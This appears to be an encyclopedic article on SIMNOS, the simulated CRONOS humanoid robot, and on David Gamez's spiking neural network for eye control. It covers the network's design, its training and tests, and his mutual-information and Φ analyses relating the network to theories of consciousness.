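# SIMNOS, the simulated CRONOS robot, and David Gamez's analysis of its neural network for consciousness

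## The CRONOS project and its simulated robot

SIMNOS was a computer simulation of a humanoid robot and its surroundings. Owen Holland, Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe developed it at the University of Essex in the mid-2000s as the virtual counterpart of CRONOS, a physical robot with a skeleton and elastic muscles modelled on a human's. Both came from a research project, also named CRONOS, that aimed to build a conscious robot.

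SIMNOS matters to the history of machine consciousness research mainly because of the work David Gamez did with it as a doctoral student at Essex. He connected its eye to a network of 17,544 simulated spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses like neurons in a brain. He used three theories of consciousness to predict which parts of the network would be conscious. Few researchers had tried to describe the experience of an artificial system before Gamez did so in *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), and he had to devise much of the method himself.

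### What counts as a conscious machine

Some researchers in machine consciousness want to build machines that have experiences, while others only want to use machines to model something that accompanies experience in humans. Gamez therefore began by defining consciousness as "the presence of a phenomenal world", meaning a stream of experience that includes colours, sounds, pains, space and time. A state is phenomenal if there is something it is like to be in it. The definition does not mention language, and it does not require a self that has the experience, because Gamez thought that minimal forms of consciousness might lack one. It also separates consciousness from being awake, since patients in a vegetative state can open their eyes, grimace or cry out and may experience nothing.

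With that definition in hand, Gamez sorted research on machine consciousness into four kinds:

- MC1: machines with the external behaviour that goes with consciousness in humans. How they produce it does not matter, and a very large lookup table would do.
- MC2: machines with cognitive characteristics that go with consciousness, such as imagination, emotions or a model of their own body.
- MC3: machines with an architecture that someone claims to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness. One example is the global workspace, in which many parallel processes compete to broadcast their information to all the others.
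- MC4: machines that have phenomenal states.

One machine can belong to several kinds at once. Stan Franklin's IDA, a program that found new postings for sailors, conversed in natural language (MC1), had simple analogues of attention and emotion (MC2) and ran on a global workspace (MC3). Franklin thought it unlikely that IDA was conscious, though he did not quite rule it out. Such doubt is usual in the field. Work of the first three kinds is fairly uncontroversial because it involves no claim about real experience, and success at it does not show that a machine is conscious (MC4). Gamez compares this to modeling the price of gold, which a program can do without any gold in the computer.

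Gamez later took a firmer view on MC4. In *Machine Consciousness*, a chapter in a later book, he revised the middle two categories and judged it very unlikely that a simulation of the brain's correlates of consciousness on a digital computer would be conscious. SIMNOS and its neural network both ran on digital computers.

### Holland's hypothesis

Holland, who led the project, came to the study of consciousness from control engineering. *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, a talk by Holland and Goodman that preceded CRONOS, started from the observation that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the intelligent ones. They reasoned by analogy with engineered systems that the most intelligent animals must have controllers that build a model, predict with it and adapt it. They suggested that something in the structure of such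 controllers might make consciousness possible.

Holland took the idea of an internal model from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions" and use it to behave intelligently. An internal model in this sense is a representation of the body or the world that an agent can run to predict the results of actions. For example, an animal can use such a model to test a leap and discover that it would fall short, without risking injury.

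Holland changed Craik's picture in one respect in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), arguing that possible actions might best take the form of interactions between two models, one of reality and one of the agent. He had reached the same division in *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2004) by imagining a robot on a complex mission in a hostile and partly unknown place. The division is practical because the agent's body stays much the same while its surroundings keep changing, so a single model of the body can serve in any number of modelled worlds.

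The step from control to consciousness relies on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that the human self is a model the brain makes of its own organism. Metzinger holds that this model is transparent, meaning that the system using it cannot recognise it as a model. Holland suggested that the model of the agent inside a robot's planning system might be transparent in the same way. It would interact with a model of the world and take that model for the world itself. The candidate for consciousness is therefore the robot's model of itself, acting in a modelled world, rather than the robot as a whole.

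If the self-model is what matters, then the body it models matters too. In *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, Holland and Knight (2006) asked what sort of body a robot would need to form a self-model that could support consciousness. "For want of any better information" they settled on a body like a human's, since human consciousness is the only kind anyone has reliable information about. That makes a human-like body a sensible place to start, but it gives no reason to think that another kind of body would fail.

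Holland and Rod Goodman had tested the claim that internal models are useful to a robot on a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory robot. As Gamez recounts, they let the Khepera follow walls and avoid obstacles while an algorithm grouped its sensor readings and motor commands into a few recurring combinations. They could draw the robot's internal map by plotting the stored combinations in sequence. They found that this model could control the robot accurately, handle new or incomplete data and detect anomalies.

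None of that bears on whether a self-model has experiences. With Goodman, Holland speculated that the self-model would "turn out to be a conscious entity", but the 2007 paper suggests only that it may be a "useful analogue" of one. Critics objected to this step from the beginning. In August 2003, when the press reported the grant, Joho the Blog's *Grant for Consciousness* (2003) called the belief that consciousness consists of an internal representation of the world the most persistent error in AI. *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a survey of a book to which Holland, Knight and Newcombe had contributed a chapter, found their approach novel and thought-provoking. It also noted that the three did not claim that CRONOS and SIMNOS were already conscious, and suggested only that a more complete version might be.

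### Money and people

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for the work from its Adventure Fund, a scheme for risky research. According to Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004), the grant was £493,290, and only 13 of almost 700 applications to the fund succeeded. Holland told the journal there was "quite a high risk of failure". The grant, number GR/S47946/01, covered three years at the universities of Essex and Bristol, and the notice *CRONOS Project* gives April 2007 as the end date.

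At Bristol, the psychologist Tom Troscianko, an expert on primate vision, led the work on the robot's visual system. At Essex, Knight built the physical robot, and Newcombe worked with Holland and Knight on the simulation and designed its link to the neural network. Hugo Gravato Marques, a doctoral student, worked on imagination, with SIMNOS as a model that CRONOS could use. Gamez, also a doctoral student, treated SIMNOS as a robot in its own right and wrote SpikeStream, the neural simulator that controlled its eye.

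### The body that SIMNOS copied

Most humanoid robots have a human shape but are conventional machines inside, with stiff motors at the joints. Holland and Knight wanted a robot that copied the body's inner mechanism too, and they coined the word "anthropomimetic" to describe it. Knight moulded the bones by hand from Polymorph, a plastic that softens in hot water at 60 °C and sets at around 30 °C. Motors and gearboxes of the kind found in electric screwdrivers drive the muscles. Each motor winds in kite line attached to an elastic cord, which tightens and pulls on the bone as a contracting muscle would. A standard motor could produce a tension of more than 520 newtons, roughly the weight of a 53-kilogram person.

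CRONOS had a torso, neck, head and arms but no legs. It had one eye, in the middle of its face, because a single camera makes visual processing far simpler. The builders defended this choice by arguing that many people perform normally on visual tasks without fusing the images from their two eyes. Holland and Knight put the proportion of such people at around 20%, and Gamez put it at 2–4%.

In a body of this sort, movement in one part spreads to the others. Pushing the arm down flexes the elbow, shifts the shoulder, and bends and twists the spine. The robot's own movements spread in the same way, and Holland and Knight called the resulting fluid, natural-looking motion "passive coordination". But when the robot repeats a movement with a weight in its hand, the arm follows a different path and stops in a different place, so a controller has to allow for the load before the movement begins.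 The eye also shakes whenever any part of the robot moves, because it sits at the far end of the structure.

These are defects in a robot built for practical work, but for Holland they were almost the purpose, because a body that can't be controlled without prediction gives a reason for its controller to contain a model of that body.

### How the simulation worked

According to Gamez, SIMNOS was meant to test Holland's ideas about internal models and to speed up the development of controllers for CRONOS. The team built it with Ageia PhysX, a games-industry software library that computes how solid objects move and collide. PhysX treats each object as a rigid body, which has mass and shape but never bends, and solves the equations of motion for all the objects at each small time step.

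The builders gave every component of the simulated robot an appropriate size and mass but simplified its shape. A bone with knobs and ridges became a cylinder with the same dimensions and mass distribution. They replaced the elastic cords with springs between matching points on the skeleton, making 41 muscles in all, and added just enough damping to reproduce the slight wobble CRONOS makes as it comes to rest. The simulated world could hold simple geometric solids or more elaborate objects from standard 3D design programs, but not yet cloth or fluids. SIMNOS could have one or two eyes, each supplying a continuous picture of this world.

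Gamez found the simulation convincing because SIMNOS moved as fluidly as CRONOS, spread loads through its body in the same way and was about as hard to control. This was a qualitative judgement, and a measured comparison of the two robots under identical commands would be stronger evidence.

Speed mattered because a robot can use a simulation to plan only if the simulation keeps up with events. To test SIMNOS under the heaviest possible load, the team set every muscle to random parameters and had the program calculate all the sensory and motor data. They then ran 3,000 time steps, dropping a new sphere at each step onto the table that held the robot. The spheres piled up, hit the robot and one another, and rolled to the floor. With 300 objects in the scene and full graphics, SIMNOS ran in soft real time (it kept pace with the clock, with some tolerance for late steps) as long as each time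 step represented more than 1/50 of a second. That was good performance for a standard personal computer of the period, but it left little room to run through many possible futures faster than they could happen, which is what planning needs most.

### Turning sensor values into spikes

SIMNOS produced numbers, such as joint angles and muscle lengths. A spiking network cannot take numbers as input because its neurons exchange identical spikes, and the information lies in which neurons fire and when. Newcombe wrote the conversion between numbers and spikes.

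His method spreads each number over a row of $N$ artificial receptors. The number, $v$, is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the receptors have their centres at equal intervals across that range, with one at each end. Receptor $n$ responds most strongly when $v$ equals its centre $\mu_n$, and less and less as $v$ moves away, along a bell curve:

$$p(n,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{(v-\mu_n)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{3(N-1)}$$

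At every time step the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each receptor and multiplies it by a scaling factor $c$. The receptor fires if $p$ exceeds the product. With $c=1$, $p$ is the probability of a spike. A larger $c$ lowers the firing rate, so at $c=2$ even a receptor whose centre matches the value exactly fires only half the time.

If five receptors have centres at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the width $\sigma$ is 1/12. When a muscle's rescaled length is 0.6 and $c=1$, the third receptor, 0.1 away, fires with a probability of about 0.49 at each step, and the fourth, 0.15 away, with a probability of about 0.20. The other three almost never fire. The network therefore receives frequent spikes from the third receptor and fewer from the fourth, and their relative rates indicate a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

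A motor command requires a number, so the program converts the spikes back into one. It counts each receptor's spikes over a window of recent steps and averages the receptors' centres, giving more weight to the receptors that fired more. In the example, this gives about 0.57 if the weights add up to one. The scheme is attractive because adding receptors reduces the small error without requiring any single neuron to fire faster. It also tolerates noise, since one stray spike hardly shifts the average.

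### SIMNOS as the robot's imagination

Holland planned for CRONOS to use SIMNOS as its internal model. Software would use the camera images to work out where the robot was and what was around it, and would keep SIMNOS and its virtual world up to date. CRONOS could then try out an action in the simulation before performing it.

Marques developed this part of the plan under the name functional imagination. In *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, Marques, Holland and Newcombe define it as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would then sense, and gain some practical benefit from doing so. A robot whose simulations don't improve what it does therefore lacks functional imagination.

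*An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* (Marques, Knight and colleagues, 2008) describes a test in which the physical robot had to knock down an object on a table. CRONOS tried candidate actions in SIMNOS instead of learning by trial and error on the real object. Because SIMNOS rendered the simulated robot and its surroundings as images, the robot's sensory system could assess the result of each attempt. When an action succeeded in simulation, CRONOS performed it physically.

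The team reported success, which is an achievement on a robot with springy muscles and 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). But their abstract gives no number of trials or success rate, so it does not show how often an action that worked in SIMNOS also worked on the physical robot. Knocking something over also doesn't require much precision, since many different swings will do it. In Gamez's terms the experiment belongs to MC2, because the robot had a working analogue of one cognitive characteristic of consciousness. Marques and colleagues claimed only a platform for further study of the robot's self-model.

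In *I think, therefore…*, a retrospective on the project for an engineering magazine, Holland told Evans-Pughe (2009) that building the infrastructure had taken most of the time. The team had hoped to turn the system loose and see what it preferred to do, but had "only just reached that stage" a year after the project's official end. Holland also expected "another mountain of engineering work" on the structures that would make up SIMNOS's ideas of itself. The original aim had been a robot that could develop a self-model, but engineers had written CRONOS's model of its body, and the self-model of Holland's hypothesis did not yet exist.

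The team meant to give CRONOS the same spike interface as SIMNOS, so that one neural network could control either robot. They did not finish it before Gamez had to submit his thesis, so he ran all his experiments on the simulation.

Holland next led ECCEROBOT, a three-year project with a €3 million grant from the European Union and partners in Munich, Zurich, Belgrade and France, where Knight had set up a robotics company. CORDIS's *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms*, the EU's record of the project, lists three goals: to build an improved anthropomimetic robot, to learn to control it, and to get some human-like cognitive features from its human-like body. The project again used physics-based internal models, now as one of three approaches to control, and this time a graphics processor ran the simulation faster than real time. Consciousness was no longer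 the main aim, but Holland told Evans-Pughe that he meant to return to it once the modelling was good enough.

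## The behaviour experiment: a network that controls the robot's eye

Marques used SIMNOS to predict what CRONOS would do. Gamez instead built the prediction into a neural network that controlled SIMNOS's eye. He wanted to analyse a network that sensed a world and acted on it. He could also have analysed a set of randomly firing neurons for consciousness, but it is difficult to describe the experience of a system that has no regular relationship with anything outside it.

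### Why Gamez chose eye movements

The task also had to suit the three theories that Gamez planned to apply. The theory by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi depends little on what a network does. Those by Metzinger and Igor Aleksander link consciousness to particular cognitive mechanisms, so there would be little to assess in a network without them. Gamez found some of Metzinger's requirements hard to build, especially transparency. He based the design on Aleksander's requirements instead, since the two sets overlapped considerably.

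Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London who later examined Gamez's thesis, had drawn up his list by introspection. In a conference tutorial, *Models Consciousness* (2004), he described five features of his own experience, beginning with the feeling of being in the middle of an "out there" world, and asked what mechanism could produce each. He thought the five were probably necessary for consciousness, but warned that a sufficient set might be very large and might vary with the investigator.

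Gamez turned the five into requirements for his network:

- Depiction is a representation of the world from the system's own point of view. The network needed neurons that respond to combinations of visual and motor information. Aleksander's example from biology was a type of cell in the monkey brain that responds to a small visual stimulus only when the eyes point in a particular direction.
- Imagination is the recall or invention of things that are not present. The network had to be able to run offline, with its visual input and motor output blocked, and its own activity had to switch it in and out of this mode.
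- Attention is the selection of what to experience, so the network had to be able to focus on different parts of the world.
- Volition is thinking ahead and choosing what to do. The network had to use its offline mode to plan, and its activity had to select the action.
- Emotion evaluates the plans. The network needed some state that represented a good or bad response to each possible action.

Controlling an eye involves all five. The eye has a limited field of view, so each movement selects the part of the scene it sees. A system can also try out a movement internally before making it. Gamez placed a red cube and a blue cube in front of SIMNOS, locked the robot's head and body, and positioned the eye so that it could view only one cube at a time. He wired the network to treat red as positive and blue as negative.

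### SpikeStream

None of the existing neural simulators suited the experiment. Most ran a network for a fixed period and were not designed to work with a robot. Gamez therefore wrote SpikeStream, which can handle up to 100,000 neurons. A conventional simulator recalculates every neuron at every time step, whereas SpikeStream recalculates only those that have just received a spike. This event-based updating saves a lot of computation when few neurons are firing, but the saving disappears as activity increases. With steps of one millisecond, a neuron that receives input from 1,000 others, each firing once a second, needs about as many updates under either method.

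SpikeStream and SIMNOS exchanged spikes at every step, and neither started the next step until both had finished. The robot's world therefore slowed down with the network, so a slow simulation did not distort the experiment. This would not work for a physical robot, because its surroundings would keep moving at normal speed.

SpikeStream was slow. Gamez tested it on a benchmark network of 4,000 neurons from *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* (2006), a review by Brette and colleagues. SpikeStream took 14 seconds to compute one second of activity, while NEST, a widely used simulator, took one second. An earlier version of the eye network, with 128 × 128 neurons for each colour and 50 for each muscle, also took too long to run, so Gamez cut these numbers to 64 × 64 and five.

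Later hardware largely removed this limit. Version 0.2 of SpikeStream passed the calculations to NeMo, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, according to SpikeStream's web page. *Three tools for the real-time simulation of embodied spiking neural networks* (Fidjeland, Gamez and colleagues, 2013) describes using this combination to simulate tens of thousands of neurons in real time. Lazdins, Fidjeland and Gamez also built a new spike interface for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that many laboratories use (*iSpike*). *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework* (Falotico, Vannucci and colleagues, 2017) counts the SIMNOS interface among the early attempts to join spiking networks to robots. It attributes the limited uptake of such systems partly to their dependence on specific robots.

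### Ten layers in a loop

The network's 17,544 neurons form ten layers, with 698,625 connections within and between them. Some layers are named after brain areas or mental functions, but Gamez meant the names only to indicate what had inspired the layers.

| Layer | Neurons | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Motor Cortex | 400 | Selects a candidate eye position |
| Motor Integration | 25 | Has one neuron for each combination of five pan and five tilt positions |
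| Eye Pan | 5 | Sets the horizontal position |
| Eye Tilt | 5 | Sets the vertical position |
| Motor Output | 675 | Sends muscle lengths to SIMNOS; only the ten eye neurons were in use |
| Vision Input | 8,192 | Receives the image, half of it for red and half for blue |
| Red Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Responds to red that the eye sees or the network predicts |
| Blue Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Does the same for blue |
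| Emotion | 25 | Starts firing in response to red and stops in response to blue |
| Inhibition | 25 | Blocks vision and movement |

A movement begins in Motor Cortex. At each step SpikeStream adds a small voltage to a random fifth of the layer's neurons. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits more distant ones, so the activity shrinks to a single cluster of two to four neurons. After a while, another cluster replaces it somewhere else in the layer. The active cluster drives one or two neurons in Motor Integration, which specify an eye position.

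Motor Integration sends its signal through Eye Pan and Eye Tilt to Motor Output, which sets the muscles that turn SIMNOS's eye. It also sends the signal to the two Sensorimotor layers. After training, the signal makes these layers produce the pattern of red or blue that the eye would receive in its new position. The layers also receive the real image from Vision Input, so a predicted colour has the same effect on the rest of the network as a seen one.

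Red Sensorimotor excites Emotion and Blue Sensorimotor inhibits it. The neurons in Emotion also excite one another, so the layer keeps firing after the red has gone and stops only when blue arrives. While Emotion fires, it keeps Inhibition silent. When Emotion stops, random noise sets off Inhibition, and its 25 neurons suppress all of Vision Input and Motor Output, which puts the network in its imagination mode. Each of these neurons connects to almost 9,000 others, and together they account for nearly a third of the network's connections.

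### How the neurons fire and learn

Gamez used a standard simplified neuron, the Spike Response Model. The voltage of neuron $i$ at time $t$ is

$$V_i(t)=\sum_j\sum_f w_{ij}\,e^{-(t-t_j^{(f)})/\tau_m}-\eta(t-\hat t_i)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$, and $t_j^{(f)}$ are the times at which spikes arrived from it. The constant $\tau_m$ sets how fast the effect of a spike fades. The last term, $\eta$, depends on the time since neuron $i$ last fired, at $\hat t_i$. It makes firing impossible for one millisecond and harder than usual for roughly ten. When $V_i$ exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires and the contributions of earlier spikes return to zero. Because Gamez set $\tau_m$ to 1, a spike keeps only 37% of its effect after one millisecond and 5% after three, so spikes add up only if they arrive almost together.

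Each neuron in Motor Integration connects to every neuron in the Sensorimotor layers. The weights start at 0.5 and the Sensorimotor threshold is 0.8, so one spike has no visible effect, but two together can fire the entire layer. Learning has to raise the weights to the neurons that match the view from each eye position and lower the others. Once a weight exceeds 0.8, a single spike through that connection is enough to fire the neuron.

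For this Gamez adapted a rule by Brader and colleagues. Ordinary spike-timing learning strengthens a connection when the incoming spike arrives before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the spike arrives afterwards. Brader's version adds a simulated calcium level, $c$, which rises by 1 each time the receiving neuron fires and then decays. *Orientation detection for self-calibrating neuromorphic systems*, which uses a rule of this kind, describes the calcium trace as a substitute for monitoring the exact timing of both neurons' spikes. When a spike arrives in Gamez's network, the weight changes as follows:

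$$w\to\begin{cases}w+0.01 & \text{if } V>0.4 \text{ and } 4<c<120\\ w-0.01 & \text{if } V\le 0.4 \text{ and } 0<c<4\end{cases}$$

A connection therefore grows stronger only if the receiving neuron has a raised voltage and has fired at least five times recently. At other times the weight drifts very slowly, upwards if it is above 0.7 and downwards if it is not, within limits of 0 and 1. The drift helps to preserve what the network has learnt.

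An eye movement takes several steps to produce a new image, because the command has to reach SIMNOS, the eye has to turn, and the image has to return through Vision Input. Without a delay, the copy of the command sent to the Sensorimotor layers would arrive while they still held the previous view, and the network would learn to associate each movement with the wrong image. Gamez delayed the copy by 11 steps so that it arrives with the image the movement produced.

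Training lasted 50,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. Gamez disconnected Inhibition for this phase, because the imagination mode interfered with learning, and let Motor Cortex move the eye at random. By the end, the network had learnt the association for most of the 25 eye positions. He had adjusted the firing thresholds and learning parameters by hand until the network did what he wanted, so its success shows that the design can work but gives little indication of how easily such behaviour would arise without tuning.

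### From blue to red

After training, Gamez reconnected Inhibition and let the network run. If the blue cube comes into view while Emotion is active and the eye is wandering at random, the blue half of Vision Input fires and excites Blue Sensorimotor, which shuts down Emotion within a few steps. Inhibition then becomes active, and both vision and movement stop. The eye still points at the blue cube, but the network no longer receives the image.

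Motor Cortex continues to produce candidate positions. Eleven steps after each candidate reaches Motor Integration, the Sensorimotor layers receive the delayed signal and show the predicted view. If the view is blue or empty, Emotion does not fire and the search continues. If it is red, Emotion starts firing and stops Inhibition from firing, so Motor Output becomes active again and the eye turns to the red cube. Gamez designed Motor Cortex to sustain its patterns so that the candidate that led to the prediction would still be active at that point.

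It doesn't necessarily stay there. Motor Cortex goes on selecting positions at random, now with real movements, until the eye meets blue again.

### The imagination test

To check the predictions, Gamez disconnected the Sensorimotor layers from Vision Input, so that their activity came only from Motor Integration. Vision Input still received the real image. He could then watch the predicted and actual views side by side as the eye moved.

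Gamez found the predictions reasonably close, but the predicted patches were often too large. Sometimes several patterns appeared at once, or a colour appeared in the prediction when the real cube was just outside the field of view. He thought this was probably because Motor Integration had switched back and forth between two positions during training, so the network learnt a mixture of their views.

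This was a rough visual comparison, with no score. But the network did not need accurate pictures to work. The Emotion layer receives connections from all over the Sensorimotor layers, so it responds to the amount of red and blue and hardly at all to shape or position. An oversized patch of red does little harm unless it leads the eye to a place where the red cube is just out of view.

In offline mode, the Sensorimotor layers receive only the proposed eye position, so the network's "imagination" is in effect recall of up to 25 memorised views of one fixed scene. If someone moved the cubes, its predictions would be wrong until it learnt the new arrangement.

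### The behaviour test

In the second test, Gamez checked whether the imagination circuit reduced the network's exposure to blue. He first ran the untrained network for 100,000 steps with Emotion and Inhibition disabled, and recorded how many neurons fired in the red and blue halves of Vision Input. He then trained the network, connected the circuit and repeated the measurements. He ran the whole procedure five times, setting up the scene afresh each time in case his positioning of the eye favoured one cube.

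Activity in the blue half fell substantially when the circuit was running. Gamez concluded that the cognitive mechanisms associated with consciousness could be useful to the system if blue could damage it.

Inhibition silences the layer in which Gamez measured the effect, so the blue reading drops whenever the network goes offline, even though the eye is still pointing at the blue cube. A circuit that shut off vision at the first sign of blue and never moved the eye again would do very well on this test. The offline periods were also long. Gamez reports that a search often took more than 5,000 steps, and 20 searches of that length would fill an entire run.

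So the test supports the claim that less blue input reached the network, which was its stated aim, but it does not show that the eye spent less time pointing at blue. Gamez observed the eye turning to red at the end of a search and supplied videos of the network in operation, but he did not report how much these movements contributed to the fall in blue input. A record of the eye's position would have settled this. Activity in the red half of Vision Input could also have helped, because blocking vision can only lower it, so any increase would have to come from where the eye was pointing, but Gamez's discussion of the result mentions only blue.

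The comparison also changed two things at once, since the first network had neither training nor a working circuit and the second had both. Training alone should not change where the eye points, because the predictions can affect movement only through Emotion and Inhibition. A more useful control would keep the circuit connected but scramble what the network had learnt. If blue activity still fell as far, accurate prediction would have contributed nothing to the result.

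Gamez also questioned whether the network did any better than a simple reflex that moved the eye from blue to a random position. Such a reflex would also reduce blue activity and would be much simpler. He argued that imagination should do better when there are many blue objects, because a random movement would probably land on another one, while the network moves the eye only when it predicts red. If 20 of the 25 positions showed blue, a reflex that chose among them at random would need five jumps on average to escape. But five quick jumps might still take much less time than one search of 5,000 steps, so the advantage would matter most where each wrong movement has serious consequences. Gamez tested neither the reflex nor a scene with many blue objects.

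The search is slow because it is random. Motor Cortex can return to positions it has already tried, and it holds each one for a time. If each prediction took about a dozen steps, a systematic pass through all 25 positions would need only about 300 steps. Gamez instead suggested using learnt associations between emotions, colours and movements to steer the choice towards a suitable position.

While the network searches for an alternative, the eye keeps pointing at whatever triggered the search. Gamez notes that if this were the sun, the retina would burn out during the search, so the system would need a reflex to turn the eye away first. Blocking the image is enough only if blue represents something merely unpleasant to look at, such as the decaying body of another SIMNOS.

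## Measurements on the network: mutual information and information integration

Gamez made two sets of measurements on the network, whose wiring he had designed and could inspect. He first traced which internal neurons carry information about what the eye sees or where it points. He then looked for groups of neurons that exchange so much information that they cannot be split into independent parts without loss. These calculations do not measure consciousness directly, so the results bear on it only if some theory connects them to it.

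### Which neurons carry information about sight and movement

Gamez treated the firing of a neuron as a mental state of the network. He called the state representational if the neuron's activity carried information about an input or output layer. To find such neurons he used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one neuron reduces uncertainty about another. For neurons $X$ and $Y$, each either firing (1) or silent (0), it is

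$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x=0}^{1}\sum_{y=0}^{1}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If the two neurons fire independently, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y)$, every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

The network enters only a few of its possible states in normal operation, so Gamez made a random 20% of the neurons in one layer fire at every step, with all other noise switched off, and recorded about 10,000 steps. He then paired the present state of each internal neuron with the state of each injected neuron up to several steps earlier, and counted how often each combination of firing and silence occurred. Each step represented 10 milliseconds, which gave neurons time to recover between spikes.

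The 20% firing rate sets a ceiling on the result. Two neurons share the most information when one copies the other perfectly, so that both fire with a probability of 0.2, both stay silent with a probability of 0.8, and they never differ:

$$I_{\max}=0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.8\times0.8}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.2\times0.2}\approx0.26+0.46=0.72\text{ bits}$$

At the other end of the range, Gamez discarded values below 0.1, since two neurons rarely share exactly nothing.

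With noise in Vision Input, both Sensorimotor layers came close to the maximum. This would be expected from the wiring, because each neuron in these layers has a strong connection from the matching point in the image. The calculation covered about 73 million pairs of neurons and took several days.

For movement, Gamez put the noise into Motor Integration. Motor Output would not have worked because it has no connections to the other layers. Eye Pan and Eye Tilt responded one step after Motor Integration. The Sensorimotor layers responded 12 steps after it, which is the built-in delay of 11 steps plus one for a spike to pass from layer to layer. Only the Sensorimotor layers shared information with both vision and movement.

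Emotion shared no mutual information above the threshold with Vision Input, although red and blue control it in the behaviour experiment. Gamez thought the many connections within Emotion probably kept it firing largely independently of Red Sensorimotor. The method is also poorly suited to a layer that responds to total amounts of colour, because it compares neurons one pair at a time. In addition, noise across both halves of Vision Input excites and inhibits Emotion at the same time. The result shows that no single point in the image shares much information with any single Emotion neuron, but the layer as a whole could still be linked to the amount of red in view. Gamez nevertheless relied on this result when he ended the movement analysis at 12 steps, which was too early to detect an effect passing from Motor Integration through the Sensorimotor layers to Emotion.

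Mutual information is symmetrical, so on its own it can't show which of two neurons influences the other, or whether a third drives both. The injected noise largely solves this problem, as randomisation does in a trial. Gamez's program fired randomly chosen neurons, and nothing else in the network was spontaneously active, so a match between an injected neuron and an internal one is hard to explain unless the first influenced the second. The delays also suggest this, because the internal neurons matched earlier states of the injected ones. Delays alone would be weaker evidence, since a third neuron could drive both with different lags. The results also agreed with the network's wiring.

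That agreement means the analysis mostly confirmed what Gamez already knew. It would reveal more about a network that had organised itself, but he thought such a network would need a subtler method than adding noise to a whole layer.

### How to measure integration

A system can hold a lot of information without integrating any of it. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, gives the example of a digital camera whose sensor has a million photodiodes. The sensor can enter $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, but no photodiode affects another, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the sensor into a million pieces. The measure Φ (phi) is zero for this sensor and high for a system whose parts have strong and varied effects on one another.

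Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, set out the version that Gamez used. It starts with a subset $S$ of the neurons, divided into two parts, $A$ and $B$. Random noise replaces the output of $A$, so that $A$ sends out every pattern it could produce, and the calculation finds how much information the response of $B$ carries about those patterns. This is the effective information from $A$ to $B$. Adding the same quantity for the opposite direction gives the total for that division:

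$$EI(A\rightleftarrows B)=MI(A^{H_{\max}};B)+MI(B^{H_{\max}};A)$$

Here $MI$ is mutual information, and the superscript marks the part that sends noise. The next step is to repeat the calculation for every other way of dividing $S$ in two and find the weakest link, called the minimum information bipartition, where $EI$ is lowest as a fraction of the most information that the smaller part could hold. *Measuring Integrated Information*, a comparison of rival measures, explains that a fraction is used because a small part can exchange only a little information, so the search would otherwise tend to select lopsided divisions, such as one neuron against all the rest. Φ is the full value of $EI$ across the weakest link.

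A complex is a subset with a Φ above zero that does not lie inside a larger subset with a higher Φ. The main complex is the one with the highest Φ in the system.

To make the calculation manageable, Tononi and Sporns treated the activity of each neuron as a continuous quantity that varies along a bell curve. The entropy (uncertainty) of a group of $n$ neurons is then

$$H=\tfrac12\ln\left[(2\pi e)^n\,|\mathrm{COV}|\right]$$

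where $|\mathrm{COV}|$ is the determinant of the matrix that records how the neurons vary together. This matrix follows from the connection weights and the assumed noise, so the calculation never uses the network's actual spikes.

An invented network of two neurons, which is not one of the published examples, is small enough to work out by hand. Each neuron has a connection of weight 0.5 to the other. To find the effective information from $A$ to $B$, remove the connection into $A$ and let $A$ produce noise of size 1. $B$ then receives half of that signal plus its own background noise of size $c$, and

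$$EI(A\to B)=\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{0.5^2}{c^2}\right)$$

With $c=0.00001$, the usual value in this work, the result is about 10.8. The other direction gives the same result, and there is only one way to divide two neurons, so Φ is about 21.6 in natural-log units. Raising the noise level to $c=0.001$, which is also tiny compared with the signal, reduces Φ by nearly half, to about 12.4.

Two neurons that can only fire or stay silent could pass at most one bit each way per step, a total of about 1.4 in the formula's units. The formula gives a far higher figure because it treats each neuron as a continuous signal that the other receives with almost perfect precision. Gamez's values of Φ are therefore useful for comparing groups of neurons within his network, but they do not measure how much information its spikes carry.

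### Searching 17,544 neurons

The number of calculations grows very quickly with the size of the network. Four neurons form 11 subsets of two or more, and there are 25 ways altogether to divide those subsets in two. For $n$ neurons the number is

$$\frac{3^n+1}{2}-2^n$$

so each extra neuron roughly triples the work. Twenty neurons need about 1.7 billion tests, and Tononi and Sporns put the practical limit at two dozen. Gamez extrapolated from smaller networks and estimated that his own would take around $10^{9000}$ years. The formula gives about $10^{8370}$ tests, so his figure looks too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude, though this makes no practical difference.

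Gamez and Newcombe developed a shortcut that they called seed expansion:

1. Choose one neuron as the seed.
2. Add one or more neurons connected to it and calculate Φ for the group.
3. Keep the new neurons if Φ has risen, and remove them if it has fallen.
4. Continue with other connected neurons until none of them raises Φ, and record the group as a complex.

This avoids testing the vast number of subsets whose neurons are not connected to one another. But a search that accepts only immediate improvements can stop too soon. If two neurons each lower Φ when added alone but raise it when added together, a search that adds neurons one at a time will leave both out.

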